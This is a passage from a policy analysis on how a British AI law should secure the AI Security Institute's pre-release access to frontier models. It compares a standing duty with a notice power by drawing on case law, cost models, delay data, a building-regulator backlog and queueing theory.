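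Part of the reasoning came from game theory. When two parties deal with each other repeatedly, each can keep the other cooperating by cooperating first, penalising a refusal and then forgiving it. A company that expects the regulator to escalate has a reason to agree early, so the regulator seldom needs its strongest powers, but it must have them for persuasion to work. AISI could keep asking for access as it does now and send a notice only if a developer refused, as Anthropic reportedly did in September.

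The argument depends on repeated dealings, which AISI has with a few developers that release new models every few months. It also depends on the regulator being able to tell when a company stops cooperating. AISI would notice the release of a model it had not tested. It would be less likely to notice if a developer gave it a weaker version of a model or used an untested one internally.

Companies also have to believe that the regulator will escalate. They might doubt this if the only serious penalty were exclusion from the British market, because the government is worried about losing American models. Fines that grow each day would be a more believable threat, at least to companies with money in Britain.

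Ayres and Braithwaite considered outside groups, but their basic game has two players, a regulator and a company. A British penalty can do little to change the behaviour of a company that is following its own government's wishes, as OpenAI and Anthropic may have been in September. At most, the penalty gives the company a reason to ask Washington for permission to cooperate.

A power that the regulator rarely uses also goes untested in court. Ofcom used section 100 regularly after it came into force in January 2024, but the first ruling on it came almost three years later. If AISI rarely used its power, the first legal challenge might come during a dispute over a model due for release within days. Publishing guidance and trying out a notice on a willing developer would reduce that risk.

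A common objection is that companies will volunteer less if they can be compelled to share. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves warned that a regulator that punishes too readily loses companies' goodwill. A cooperative developer can give AISI an early version of a model, explain an odd result over the phone or lend an engineer for an afternoon, and a notice could not list all of that in advance. Once AISI could compel access, the developer's lawyers might worry that volunteering anything would prompt further demands, and advise the developer to hand over only what the law required.

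Ofcom's experience offers some support for this. Meta, TikTok and X fought its notices in court, and Meta gave inaccurate answers to other notices. But none of the three had a voluntary arrangement with Ofcom like the one some developers have with AISI, so their behaviour doesn't show that compulsion destroyed goodwill.

Careful drafting could meet part of the objection. The Online Safety Act 2023 restricts the use of compelled answers as evidence in criminal cases against the people who gave them. An AI law could similarly stop the regulator from basing a penalty on anything a developer had volunteered. Developers would still worry about leaks and about AISI telling ministers that a model was dangerous.

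A reserve power would probably make the least difference for developers that already cooperate, unless they stopped cooperating. It might make the most difference for a company such as Meta, which has a large British business but was not among the developers Narayan named as giving AISI pre-deployment access.

### Two borderline forms

If AISI adopted a policy of sending every frontier developer a notice before every release, developers would soon treat it much like a standing duty, but their obligation would still depend on AISI's choice. If AISI lost half its staff, it could legally send fewer notices the next day. A new minister could have the policy dropped without asking Parliament. AISI also could not apply the policy mechanically, because English courts require a public body with discretion to stay willing to hear why a particular case is different.

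Parliament could instead oblige the regulator to send the notices, as it did with Ofcom's annual transparency notices. According to Ofcom's *Statement* on its information powers, Ofcom must also send notices ordering the relevant regulated services to preserve data when a coroner supplies certain information about a child's death, and it may choose to send the same kind of notice to certain others. If the regulator has no lawful choice about sending a notice, Parliament has in substance created a standing duty, although a developer would still owe nothing if the regulator did not send it.

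A notice can also impose continuing obligations. For example, AISI might send one developer a notice requiring access to each new frontier model 30 days before release, until AISI cancelled the notice. While the notice was in force, the developer would have the same obligations as under a standing duty, but its competitors would have none. This is close to designation, a formal decision that places a named company under continuing duties.

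Ofcom's notices can already require information "at specified intervals". A court might find that those words don't cover model releases, which follow no fixed timetable, so an AI law should cover releases expressly.

The Clement-Jones test could hardly support a continuing notice, because AISI cannot show that a model's capabilities pose a material risk before the model exists. AISI might meet the "reasonably requires" test if, for example, the developer had repeatedly released models without warning. But that reason could no longer apply if the developer changed its behaviour, so the notice should expire after a year or two unless AISI renewed it. The developer should also have a fuller right to object than it would need against a notice for one model, because one decision would bind it for several releases.

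## Predictability for developers

A developer under a continuing notice knows what access it will have to give for its next few releases. If the regulator sends a separate notice for each model, the developer has to guess. It may want to know whether it will have to give access to a particular model or, if it is sure of that, when the testers will start and how long they will need. Or it may worry mainly about what will happen once the regulator has the results.

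Under a standing duty with a clear computing-power threshold, a developer can tell whether it must give access as soon as it knows how much computing power it will use. It can also work out the timing if the Act sets a start date relative to release and a number of testing days. Under a notice power, it learns both only when it receives the notice. Neither the duty nor the power determines what happens after the test results.

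### The argument for a standing duty

The case for preferring the duty on this criterion runs as follows:

1. Developers plan their releases weeks or months ahead.
2. Under a general rule, they can work out before they plan whether they will owe access, when and for how long.
3. Under a notice power, they cannot work this out until a notice arrives, possibly after they have made their plans.
4. Access is therefore more predictable under a standing duty than under a notice power.

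Developers seem to plan around a testing period when they know its length. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a US executive order issued in June, set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. Lawyers promptly advised developers to consider allowing for those 30 days in their release timelines, and customers to prepare for possible delays (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). The length mattered to the industry. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

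A developer may bring a release forward because a competitor has launched a model, or delay it because of a late fault. If the developer has a duty to give access 30 days before release, the access date moves with the release date. When a release is delayed, the developer may also have changed the model since the testers saw it, and unless the Act deals with this, the developer won't know whether the 30 days start again.

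Whether developers can work out their obligations from a general rule depends on how it is drafted. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute called "frontier AI" a poorly defined term, and recommended that the Act largely leave details such as thresholds and model access for competent authorities to settle later. There are good reasons to do that with a fast-moving technology, but until the details appeared, a developer reading the Act would learn only that it might have to give some kind of access at some point.

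Detailed definitions can also be unclear. The July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "substantial modification" of a model as a significant change in how a developer deploys it, such as a new feature, that makes a catastrophic risk assessment necessary. A developer adding a feature would have to decide whether the model needed an assessment before it could tell whether the change was substantial. The bill gives officials 180 days after enactment to write criteria. A British duty that covered updates in similar words would leave developers unsure about most of their releases, since most releases are updates.

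The same bill makes its compute threshold much more predictable. Officials may raise the threshold but not lower it, and a change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after they publish it. A developer planning a release five months ahead would know which threshold applied.

A right to ask whether a model is covered would also help developers. The American executive order lets them ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model", which they need to do because officials set the threshold through a classified process. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which sets out the powers to demand information and evaluate models in published law. A British Act could have a published threshold and still let developers ask about doubtful cases. If the answer bound the regulator, the developer could rely on it even where the definition was vague.

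A developer facing a bare notice power can't predict what notices it will receive, and it can't learn much from AISI's past testing. When an MP or peer asked in January 2026 whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". A developer whose models AISI has tested several times can extrapolate from that experience, but a newcomer has none.

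Parliament could keep notices and reduce this uncertainty by setting a minimum warning period and a maximum testing period. Developers could then plan for the longest test the law allowed. Some would reserve time for a test that never happened, but they would know in advance how much time they might waste.

### What follows from the results

The argument covers only access, and a developer may care more about the test results. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations. Even if a developer sets aside a month for testing, it cannot schedule repairs for faults that nobody has found yet.

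The government may also act under a power other than its testing law. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US commerce secretary ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to that model and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order was an export control, so even a perfectly clear testing law would not have helped Anthropic foresee it.

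In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Some developers might therefore prefer a strong power with known rules to a weak one without them.

A British Act could set a date by which the regulator must give the developer its findings, and could list what the regulator may do with them. Parliament could attach those rules to either a duty or a notice power, so they are no reason to prefer one over the other. They would be essential under an approval requirement such as Baroness Kidron's, which sets no deadline for AISI.

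### Making discretion predictable

Supporters of a notice power can reply that the regulator could publish the criteria it will use. Kenneth Culp Davis, an American professor of administrative law, made the general case for this in *Discretionary Justice* (1969). He accepted that officials need some discretion, but wanted to remove what was unnecessary and to "confine", "structure" and "check" the rest. According to Reiss's review, *Culp: Discretionary Justice* (1970), Davis relied mainly on rules to confine discretion, openness to structure it, and supervision and review to check it.

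A rule might exempt models below a certain size from access notices. The regulator could publish its criteria for choosing among the rest and give reasons with each notice, and a tribunal could hear appeals. Davis was mainly concerned with injustice to individuals. Equal treatment is different from predictability, but if officials treat similar cases alike, a developer can estimate how they will treat its own.

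Davis wanted rules to "the optimum degree for each power in each set of circumstances", not as many as possible. Reiss, a sociologist, complained that Davis never explained how to find that optimum and offered no before-and-after evidence that his reforms worked. He also argued that rules can create new discretion, because officials have to choose which rule to apply. That could easily happen here. A developer would learn little from criteria such as "novel capabilities" or "significant public interest", since an official could fit almost any model under one of them. Criteria based on facts the developer already knows would be much more useful, such as how much more computing power the new model took than the last one AISI tested.

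English judges would not normally force a regulator to publish criteria. In 2024 Northumbrian Water challenged a decision by the water regulator, Ofwat, on how much the company should bear of the cost of supply interruptions after a storm. Ofwat had not adopted a policy beforehand. The Court of Appeal held that public bodies have no general common-law duty to adopt one, as Daly explains in *Policies and Publicity*. Davis, too, often offered no legal means of making agencies reform and seemed to appeal to "administrators' better instincts", as Havighurst observed in his *Foreword* (1972) to a collection of papers on Davis's book. Parliament would do better to require the regulator to publish its criteria before it sends its first notice.

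### What published criteria are worth in court

A public body must follow its published policy unless it has good reasons not to. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Lumba v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), in which two foreign nationals who had served prison sentences challenged their detention pending deportation. The Home Office's published policy was to presume release, but from April 2006 to September 2008 officials applied an unpublished policy that the then home secretary privately described as a "near blanket ban" on release.

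The court held that the secret policy was unlawful. People have a right to know the policy that officials will apply to them, in enough detail to argue their case before officials decide it. The court also confirmed that officials may announce what they will normally do, so long as they consider each case individually. A regulator could therefore announce that it would normally send a notice for every model of a certain kind. A developer could plan on that basis and go to court if the regulator secretly did something else.

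That protection has limits. *Lumba* concerned imprisonment, and judges may expect less openness about testing a commercial product. The court also accepted that there might be compelling reasons, such as national security, not to publish some policies. A regulator worried about biological weapons or cyber-attacks might well rely on that exception to keep secret which capabilities would prompt a notice.

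Winning in court may not help a developer much either. The two men in *Lumba* (2011) received only nominal damages, because the Home Office could lawfully have detained them under its published policy, according to the UK Constitutional Law Association's note on the case. A developer would usually want a ruling before its release date rather than damages afterwards.

A regulator also cannot treat its own criteria as absolute. In *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), a company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The government could give grants for new equipment but had decided not to fund any item under £25. The House of Lords allowed this policy. Lord Reid accepted that a large authority might develop a policy "so precise that it could well be called a rule", provided it would still listen to "anyone with something new to say". Viscount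 Dilhorne added that the government was right to make its policy known, since this could save companies the expense of hopeless applications.

A regulator could thus make its criteria as precise as a threshold in an Act, but it would have to listen to a developer that asked for an exemption. Few developers would mind that. They would have more reason to worry that a regulator with good reasons could send a notice to a developer that its criteria appeared to leave out. British Oxygen did not face this risk, because it was asking for money and an exception could only have helped it. Parliament could forbid such notices, but the regulator would then be unable to act in some of the unexpected cases for which a notice power is most useful.

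Policies can also change between the planning and release of a model, and a person is generally entitled to a decision under the policy in force when the decision is made. The Home Office replaced its published presumption of release with a presumption of detention in September 2008, then reversed the change in January 2009 after losing in the High Court. An Act could require the regulator to give 180 days' warning of new criteria, as the FRONTIER Act does for new thresholds.

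### A release planned in March

Suppose a developer decides on 2 March to release a model on 15 June. The model will use four times as much computing power as the developer's last one, which AISI tested. The model is clearly above the standing duty's threshold, so the developer must give access 30 days before release.

The notice power without criteria lets the regulator demand access at 14 days' notice and test for up to 20 days. The regulator sends its notice on 25 May.

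Under the notice power with criteria, the regulator has announced that it will normally require 30 days' pre-release access to any model that uses at least twice the computing power of the developer's last tested model. It has also promised to decide within 28 days of learning the release date. The developer reports its date on 2 March.

| | Standing duty | Notices without criteria | Notices with published criteria |
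|---|---|---|---|
| March | The developer knows it must give access by 16 May. | It knows only that a notice might come. | It expects a notice, and receives one on 30 March requiring access by 16 May. |
| April | It prepares a version for the testers. | It must decide whether to prepare a version that nobody has requested. | It prepares a version for the testers. |
| May | Testing starts on 16 May. | It hears nothing until 25 May, when a notice demands access by 8 June. | Testing starts on 16 May. |
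| June | It can release on 15 June. | It can release on 15 June, a week into testing, or wait until testing ends on 28 June. | It can release on 15 June. |

None of the three laws requires approval, so the developer can lawfully release on 15 June in every case. But in March it cannot know what the testers will find or how ministers will react.

By April, a developer that can rely on published criteria knows as much about access as one under a standing duty. In March it is slightly less certain, because the regulator could still decide against a notice. The difference would be greater if the new model used only one and a half times as much computing power as the last. The developer would then expect no notice based on the criteria, but an incident in May might give the regulator a good reason to send one.

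Suppose a competitor announces a launch, and on 8 May the developer decides it wants to release on 1 June. Under the standing duty, it cannot release until 7 June, even if it hands over the model that day. The developer with a notice from March has the same problem, but it can ask the regulator to accept a shorter test. Without criteria, the developer has received no notice by 8 May and is free to release on 1 June, since the notice of 25 May would not require access until a week after the release.

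## Administrative burden on developers and the state

A standing duty and a notice power create mostly the same kinds of cost, but at different times and for different people. Even a developer that knows in March that it must give access by 16 May has to pay engineers to set up a secure way for outsiders to use an unreleased model, prepare a version without safeguards and answer the testers' questions. The state has to pay for writing the law and then for applying it.

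| Cost | Standing duty | Notice power |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the law | Officials settle the threshold, trigger, kind of access and testing period in advance. | The Act can be shorter, because the regulator settles many details in each notice. |
| Working out scope | Every developer near the threshold checks its own models. | The regulator gathers enough information to choose. |
| Preparing secure access | Every developer in scope pays, for every covered release. | Developers that receive a notice pay. Others may prepare in case they get one. |
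| Staff time | Both sides can repeat a routine. | Each notice may demand something different. |
| Delayed release | Developers can plan around a known testing period. | A late notice can interrupt a launch. |
| Justifying and defending decisions | Disputes are mostly about scope. | The regulator gives reasons for each notice and may have to defend it in court. |

Delay is probably a developer's largest cost. If a new model would bring in £5 million a week from British customers, a four-week delay would cost up to £20 million, less whatever those customers spent later. A few engineers would cost far less for a month. But testing delays a release only if the developer would otherwise have been ready sooner. If AISI tests the model while the developer finishes its own checks, there may be no delay.

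How much work the regulator must do to justify a notice depends on the legal test. It might need only a few pages to show that it reasonably requires access, but under a material-risk test it would need evidence about each model. Ofcom consulted Meta, TikTok and X before sending its final notices and still had to defend them in the High Court. Developers could also go to court over a standing duty, for example by arguing that their models fall below the threshold. But a ruling on how to measure computing power would settle that question for all developers, whereas after a ruling that one notice was proportionate, the next could still be challenged on its own facts.

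### Kaplow's break-even point

Economists and lawyers often approach this kind of choice through Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or official decides what a standard requires afterwards. For example, a 70 mph speed limit is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard.

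Somebody has to study roads, cars and accidents before choosing 70 mph, so the rule costs more to write. After that, drivers and police only have to look at the speed. Under the standard, each driver has to work out what is reasonable and each court has to work it out again. The rule therefore costs less to apply, and it becomes the cheaper option once enough cases arise:

break-even number of cases = extra cost of writing the rule ÷ saving per case

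Suppose a detailed access duty costs £3 million more to write than a bare notice power, because officials have to consult developers, choose a threshold and specify the kinds of access. Suppose it then saves £250,000 per model, because nobody has to argue about whether the developer owes access or on what terms. The two laws would cost the same at 12 models (£3 million divided by £250,000), and the duty would be cheaper from the 13th onwards.

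Both figures are invented. For scale, £3 million is less than 4% of AISI's annual funding, which Business Quarter puts at £80 million. If the saving were only £50,000 per model, the break-even point would rise to 60 models.

Access duties and notices don't fit the model perfectly. A developer that receives a notice can read in advance what it has to do, whereas a driver has to guess what a court will later call reasonable. The regulator therefore does much of the work of deciding what the law requires.

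A standing duty can also be a standard in Kaplow's sense. Baroness Kidron's clause applies to every product in its scope, but AISI would have to decide case by case what "a given level of confidence" means. The clause would therefore cost little to write but a lot to apply. A notice power with precise published criteria would be much closer to a rule, and the regulator would have to do much of the £3 million of work to write those criteria.

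Officials also don't know how much of a burden access places on developers, while developers do. A regulator that consults on a draft notice can learn about that burden and adjust its demands, but the developer has a reason to exaggerate. Under a fixed duty, a developer gains nothing by exaggerating once the law is in force, although it can lobby beforehand. The work of writing the duty may also recur, because officials will have to revise a threshold as models change.

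### How many releases a duty would cover

A narrow duty might cover roughly the models AISI already tests. A minister told the Lords on 8 January 2026 that AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). AISI had then existed for about 26 months, so it had tested around 14 models a year. A broad duty might cover every language model the main developers release. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), counted 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, or about 47 a year.

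Both figures are rough, and neither uses a compute threshold. AISI's total may include models it tested after release, and it excludes any that developers withheld from it. GovAI's average includes early years when companies released few models, and it covers only four companies, which do not include xAI or any Chinese developer. A broad duty could therefore cover well over 47 releases a year.

The invented duty would break even in about ten months under the narrow scope (14 models a year) and about three months under the broad one (47 models a year). Even if the extra writing cost were £15 million, it would break even in a little over four years under the narrow scope and about 15 months under the broad one.

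The main attraction of notices is that the regulator can test fewer models than it would under a duty, but this comparison assumes that it would test the same ones. Suppose each test costs the developer and the state a combined £1 million under a duty and £1.25 million under a notice. With 14 covered releases, the duty costs £17 million in its first year, including the £3 million for writing it. Notices for all 14 would cost £17.5 million, but notices for only six would cost £7.5 million. In later years the duty costs £14 million, so notices are cheaper unless the regulator sends at least 12 a year.

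The number of tests therefore affects the total burden much more than the saving on each test. A regulator that tests six models instead of 14 also learns less, and one of the eight it leaves untested could be dangerous. The lower burden is a benefit only if the regulator can tell which models it can safely leave out.

Annual averages also understate the workload in busy periods. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, does not cover four recent releases because its evidence collection ended on 8 November: Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A duty to give 30 days' access would probably have put all four in testing at once. The regulator would have needed enough staff to test them all that month or had to let a queue form, whereas a notice power would have let it choose to test only two.

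### Whether regulation has delayed releases

GovAI compared model releases in the EU and UK with the American releases to find out how often developers had released models late or not at all, and whether regulation was the cause. Its researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference. Developers had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

Smith, who opposes the government's October amendment, cites these figures as evidence that "regulatory friction" already delays British access to frontier models. GovAI's findings provide some support for this claim. GovAI found 68 delays and non-releases, apparently counting the two markets separately, and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. It attributed another nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or a product that was not ready.

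The attribution is plausible but weak. Public sources show what companies said or what journalists inferred, and a company may blame a regulator rather than admit its product was late. GovAI also could not observe what the same company would have done without the law. It acknowledges that regulation may not have been the only cause even in the 56 cases.

The regulation was mostly data protection law, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but its data ended in May 2026, before the Act's rules on general-purpose models became enforceable in August. Britain had no testing law, so the 7% is not evidence of how developers would respond to one.

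The UK and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet companies delayed or withheld more releases in the EU. GovAI's explanation is that EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. If that is right, a vague access law could delay releases even if it required little of developers. The risk would be greater with a bare power to issue notices, which is vaguer than a duty with a clear threshold.

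The percentages also make the delays look more important than they were. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many tests. The EU did once, when Anthropic released the web version of Claude 3 Opus there 71 days late. Delays became rarer over time, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026, although developers gave some specialised models only to selected customers.

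### Which form is more likely to cost Britain access

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, explains how British rules could cause the country to lose access to frontier models, as Reynolds fears. Companies may leave the UK market if the government imposes requirements they do not already meet. The EU can expect more compliance because its market is larger. The paper also says the Trump administration might treat foreign regulation of American models as overreach.

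Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI already give AISI pre-deployment access, so a duty to provide roughly the same access would add little to their costs and give them little reason to leave the British market. Meta, which Narayan did not name as giving such access, is more likely to leave. GovAI found that Meta had delayed or withheld about 15% of its releases in the UK, roughly twice the overall rate. If Reynolds is right, Britain is more likely to get some companies' models late than to lose frontier models altogether.

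A standing duty adds a known cost to every covered release. A developer could respond by launching in Britain a month after the United States, or by not offering a minor model in Britain at all. A broad duty would make these responses more common, because it would cover many models whose British sales might not justify the cost of preparing them for testing.

With a notice power, most releases would carry no such burden, and the law might change nothing at first. But if the regulator kept its power in reserve, it would send notices mainly to developers that had already refused to cooperate. These developers have the strongest reasons to stay away, perhaps including a request from their own government. A notice also names one company, usually an American one, so the US government might object more strongly to it than to a general rule. The regulator would then have to withdraw the notice or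 risk losing access to what might be the most capable model available.

A notice power would carry less risk for ministers than a standing duty when the law passed, but possibly more when it was first used. A narrow duty that required little more of cooperative developers than they already give would probably be no riskier than a notice power that the regulator intended to use. An approval requirement would be riskier than either, because a developer could comply fully with the law and still be unable to sell its model.

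Britain could also lose access even if it passes no law, as the White House's request in September showed. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation is. Neither a duty nor a notice power would remove that barrier.

### Testing the same model for several governments

Developers would often also be giving the same model to American testers, for up to 30 days under the voluntary American scheme. A 30-day British testing period might add no delay if it ran at the same time, but the two periods could take 60 days in total if AISI had to wait for the Americans to finish.

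Running the tests at the same time would still leave some duplicated work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by an American think tank, found that countries and US states disagree on key definitions and scope. A developer may therefore have to check whether each law covers its model, and then prepare different versions and documents for each government. *From Turing to Tomorrow* recommends aligning British rules with existing international commitments and with the EU's requirements for the most powerful systems. That would reduce the work under either form of law.

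AISI could also accept another government's results, but its access to them has become less certain. CAISI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). CAISI might still share results privately, but AISI would need to know which version of a model CAISI had tested and how. Some duplication is also worth the extra burden, since a second team may find a fault that the first missed.

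A regulator with a notice power can avoid duplicate testing by sending no notice, or by demanding only the tests that nobody else has done. Under a standing duty, the developer owes access even if the regulator already has good results from elsewhere. To prevent this, Parliament would have to let the regulator waive all or part of the duty, and the regulator would then need a fair way to decide on waivers.

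### Smaller developers

Setting up secure access costs a small company almost as much as a large one. A cost of £500,000 would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a developer with £500 million and 10% for one with £5 million. The smaller company may also have to take engineers off product development to help the testers.

A high compute threshold would exempt most small companies, because few of them can afford to train a model that large. But a company that fine-tunes a large model might still have to pay lawyers to find out whether it must count the compute used to train the original model, even if the answer turned out to be no. A published rule on fine-tuning, or a free ruling from the regulator, would be cheaper for everyone.

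Under a notice power, a small company has no compliance costs unless the regulator serves it a notice, and the regulator can adjust the deadline and the kind of access to what the company can manage. But a company without in-house lawyers is less able to contest an unreasonable demand, and may comply because that is cheaper than going to court. The regulator could reduce the burden under either a standing duty or a notice power by providing its own secure testing system, so that a small developer would only have to load its model onto that system.

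## Whether the regulator can test what it receives and know what to ask for

Even if a developer only has to load its model onto the regulator's system, someone still has to test it. Under a standing duty, developers may send the regulator more models than its staff can test. Under a notice power, the regulator controls its workload but may never hear of a model it should have tested. A dangerous model could go untested either way, although under the duty the regulator would know which models it had not tested.

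### AISI's money, staff and tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its funding is £66 million per financial year. Business Quarter reported £80 million, a figure from Metreweli's speech in Doha that may include more recent money. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that the government announced another £120 million for AISI in October. It is unclear how many years this covers, but over three years it would add £40 million a year.

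AISI's 100 or so technical staff divide their time between testing models and researching safeguards, human control of AI systems and the effects of AI on people's views. AISI also funds outside researchers. It tested 16 models in its first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. It had tested over 30 after two years, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), so the pace seems to have stayed much the same.

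AISI does not appear to publish how long its evaluations take. The voluntary American scheme allows up to 30 days, but evaluations may have no natural length, because testers can stop after a week or keep trying new prompts for months. AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and that cheaper ones can understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If the number of models doubled and the budget stayed the same, AISI could probably still test every model, but less thoroughly.

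More money would help only if AISI could find the staff. It pays less than the private sector, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn it against overstretching its technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset. They want it to do more work besides pre-release testing, and a broad access duty would leave less time for the other work. AISI can buy in some help. DSIT, the government's science department, sought an outside organisation to work on evaluations through a tender titled *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*.

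### Gateway two

England already has a duty to submit every case to a specialist regulator, and for its first two years the regulator could not keep up. After the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in 2017, Parliament created the Building Safety Regulator (BSR) through the Building Safety Act 2022. The strictest rules cover blocks of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall, according to Cripps' *From bottleneck to breakthrough*. These buildings go through three checks, or gateways: one at the planning stage, one before building work starts and one before residents move in. At gateway two, the BSR has to approve the design.

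Regulations made in 2023 require the applicant to give the BSR detailed drawings, an explanation of how the design complies with building regulations, a fire and emergency file, and a declaration about the competence of the designers and builders. The applicant must also submit plans for controlling construction, managing design changes and reporting safety incidents.

The BSR should decide within 12 weeks for a new building and eight weeks for work on an existing one, according to Johnson and Bool's *Unpacking the Building Safety Regulator reforms that aim to unlock high-rise delays*. It rarely did. Pinsent Masons' *Regulator needs more support as building safety decision backlog grows* describes a backlog that built up between October 2023 and March 2025. By July 2025 the average wait was 36 weeks, according to Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator triples rate of Gateway 2 decisions*.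 In November 2025 the BSR was taking 44 weeks to decide on remediation, which means repairs to unsafe existing buildings, and was approving only 32% of applications.

Browne Jacobson's *England's Gateway regime* reports that people in the industry blamed the BSR's trouble recruiting enough people with the right skills, and applicants' failure to understand what it wanted. Other evidence supports both explanations. The BSR's *Building control approval applications data October 2025* (2025) lists building inspectors, fire engineers and structural engineers among the categories of what was blocking cases, so a case could be waiting for just one scarce specialist. Smoke Control Association's *Latest data reveals delays at Gateway Two* (2026) records that 48% of the 621 applications that left the system between February and May 2026 were invalid or withdrawn. Applicants were not solely to blame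 for that. Ian McDermott, who chairs a group of London housing associations, told PoliticsHome that the BSR used to be "a bit of a black box", and Oram (2026) argues in *Gateway approvals* that it needed to give clearer guidance and interpret the rules more consistently.

During 2025 the Building Safety Regulator (BSR) set up a central unit for new buildings and began sending batches of applications to outside engineering firms. It made more than 700 decisions in the last quarter of that year, up from just over 200 in the first. *Building control approval application data November 2025 to January 2026* (BSR, 2026) reports that the regulator had planned to clear its older new-build cases by 31 December, but 29 were still open on 20 January. It published new guidance in June 2026. By the end of that month 335 people, most of them from outside organisations, were working on applications (BSR,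 2026).

The table compares those June figures with the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) for the 12 weeks to 1 November.

| | New buildings and conversions | External remediation | Internal refurbishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory limit | 12 weeks | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Median wait, June 2026 | 22 weeks | 35 weeks | 28 weeks |
| Median wait, November 2026 | 20 weeks | 32 weeks | 30 weeks |
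| Live cases, June 2026 | 138 | 342 | 952 |
| Live cases, November 2026 | 183 | 292 | 1,116 |

The approval rate had reached 92%, and waits for new buildings were much shorter than in 2025, though still well over the limit. But the number of live cases in these three categories rose from 1,432 to 1,591. One reason was a new levy on developers that took effect on 1 October. Applications for high-rise buildings rose from 17 in July to 64 in September as companies tried to apply before the levy began, then fell to six in October. The BSR had expected this and sorted the applications as they arrived.

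### Where the comparison with AI fails

Gateway two requires approval before building can start, so delays in approval hold up construction. These delays are strong evidence about Baroness Kidron's clause, but much weaker evidence about a duty that covers only access.

The BSR also has a much larger caseload. It received 705 applications in the 12 weeks to late June 2026, or about 59 a week, while GovAI's count suggests that a broad AI duty might cover about 47 models a year. Most of those models would come from a few developers, who would soon learn what the regulator wanted. This could save time, as the BSR finds that well-prepared applications move about 50% faster.

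In other ways, testing AI is harder. The BSR checks a design against building regulations, but nobody has equivalent rules for deciding that a model is safe. AISI says current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A twenty-week wait is also a much larger share of an AI model's life than of a building's, and a developer can launch in another country in the meantime.

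An AI law would cause similar delays to remediation if it required approval for updates as well as new models. An update that fixed a dangerous fault would wait in the same queue as everything else, and the public would keep using the faulty version. The law should let such fixes go ahead while the regulator tests them.

### A queue for testing

A queue can be long even when the regulator has enough staff for the average workload. The simplest way to see this is a model from queueing theory with one line of models and one testing team:

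average time in the system = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

Suppose the team can test 24 models a year, or about one every 15 days. If 12 models arrive each year, the average time from a model's arrival to the end of its test is 1 ÷ (24 − 12) years, or about a month. With 20 arrivals, it is a quarter of a year, or 13 weeks. With 23, it is a whole year, even though the team can still test slightly more models than arrive.

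Waits grow because the team cannot use a month without arrivals to test models it has not yet received. When four models then arrive together, the last has to wait for the other three. A team with plenty of spare capacity soon clears the backlog, but one that is busy 96% of the time (23 out of 24) may take years.

The formula assumes that models arrive at random, independently of one another and at a steady average rate. It also assumes that test lengths vary a lot, with many short tests and a few very long ones, that the team tests models in the order they arrive, and that no developer gives up waiting. The results are long-run averages, which exist only if models arrive more slowly than the team can test them, because otherwise the queue keeps growing.

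Some of these assumptions are too pessimistic. If every test took exactly 15 days, the average time with 20 arrivals would fall from 13 weeks to between seven and eight. AISI can also test several models at once. But developers often release models within days of their competitors, and this bunching lengthens queues. A law could also cause bunching if developers rushed to submit models before stricter rules took effect, as builders did before the levy.

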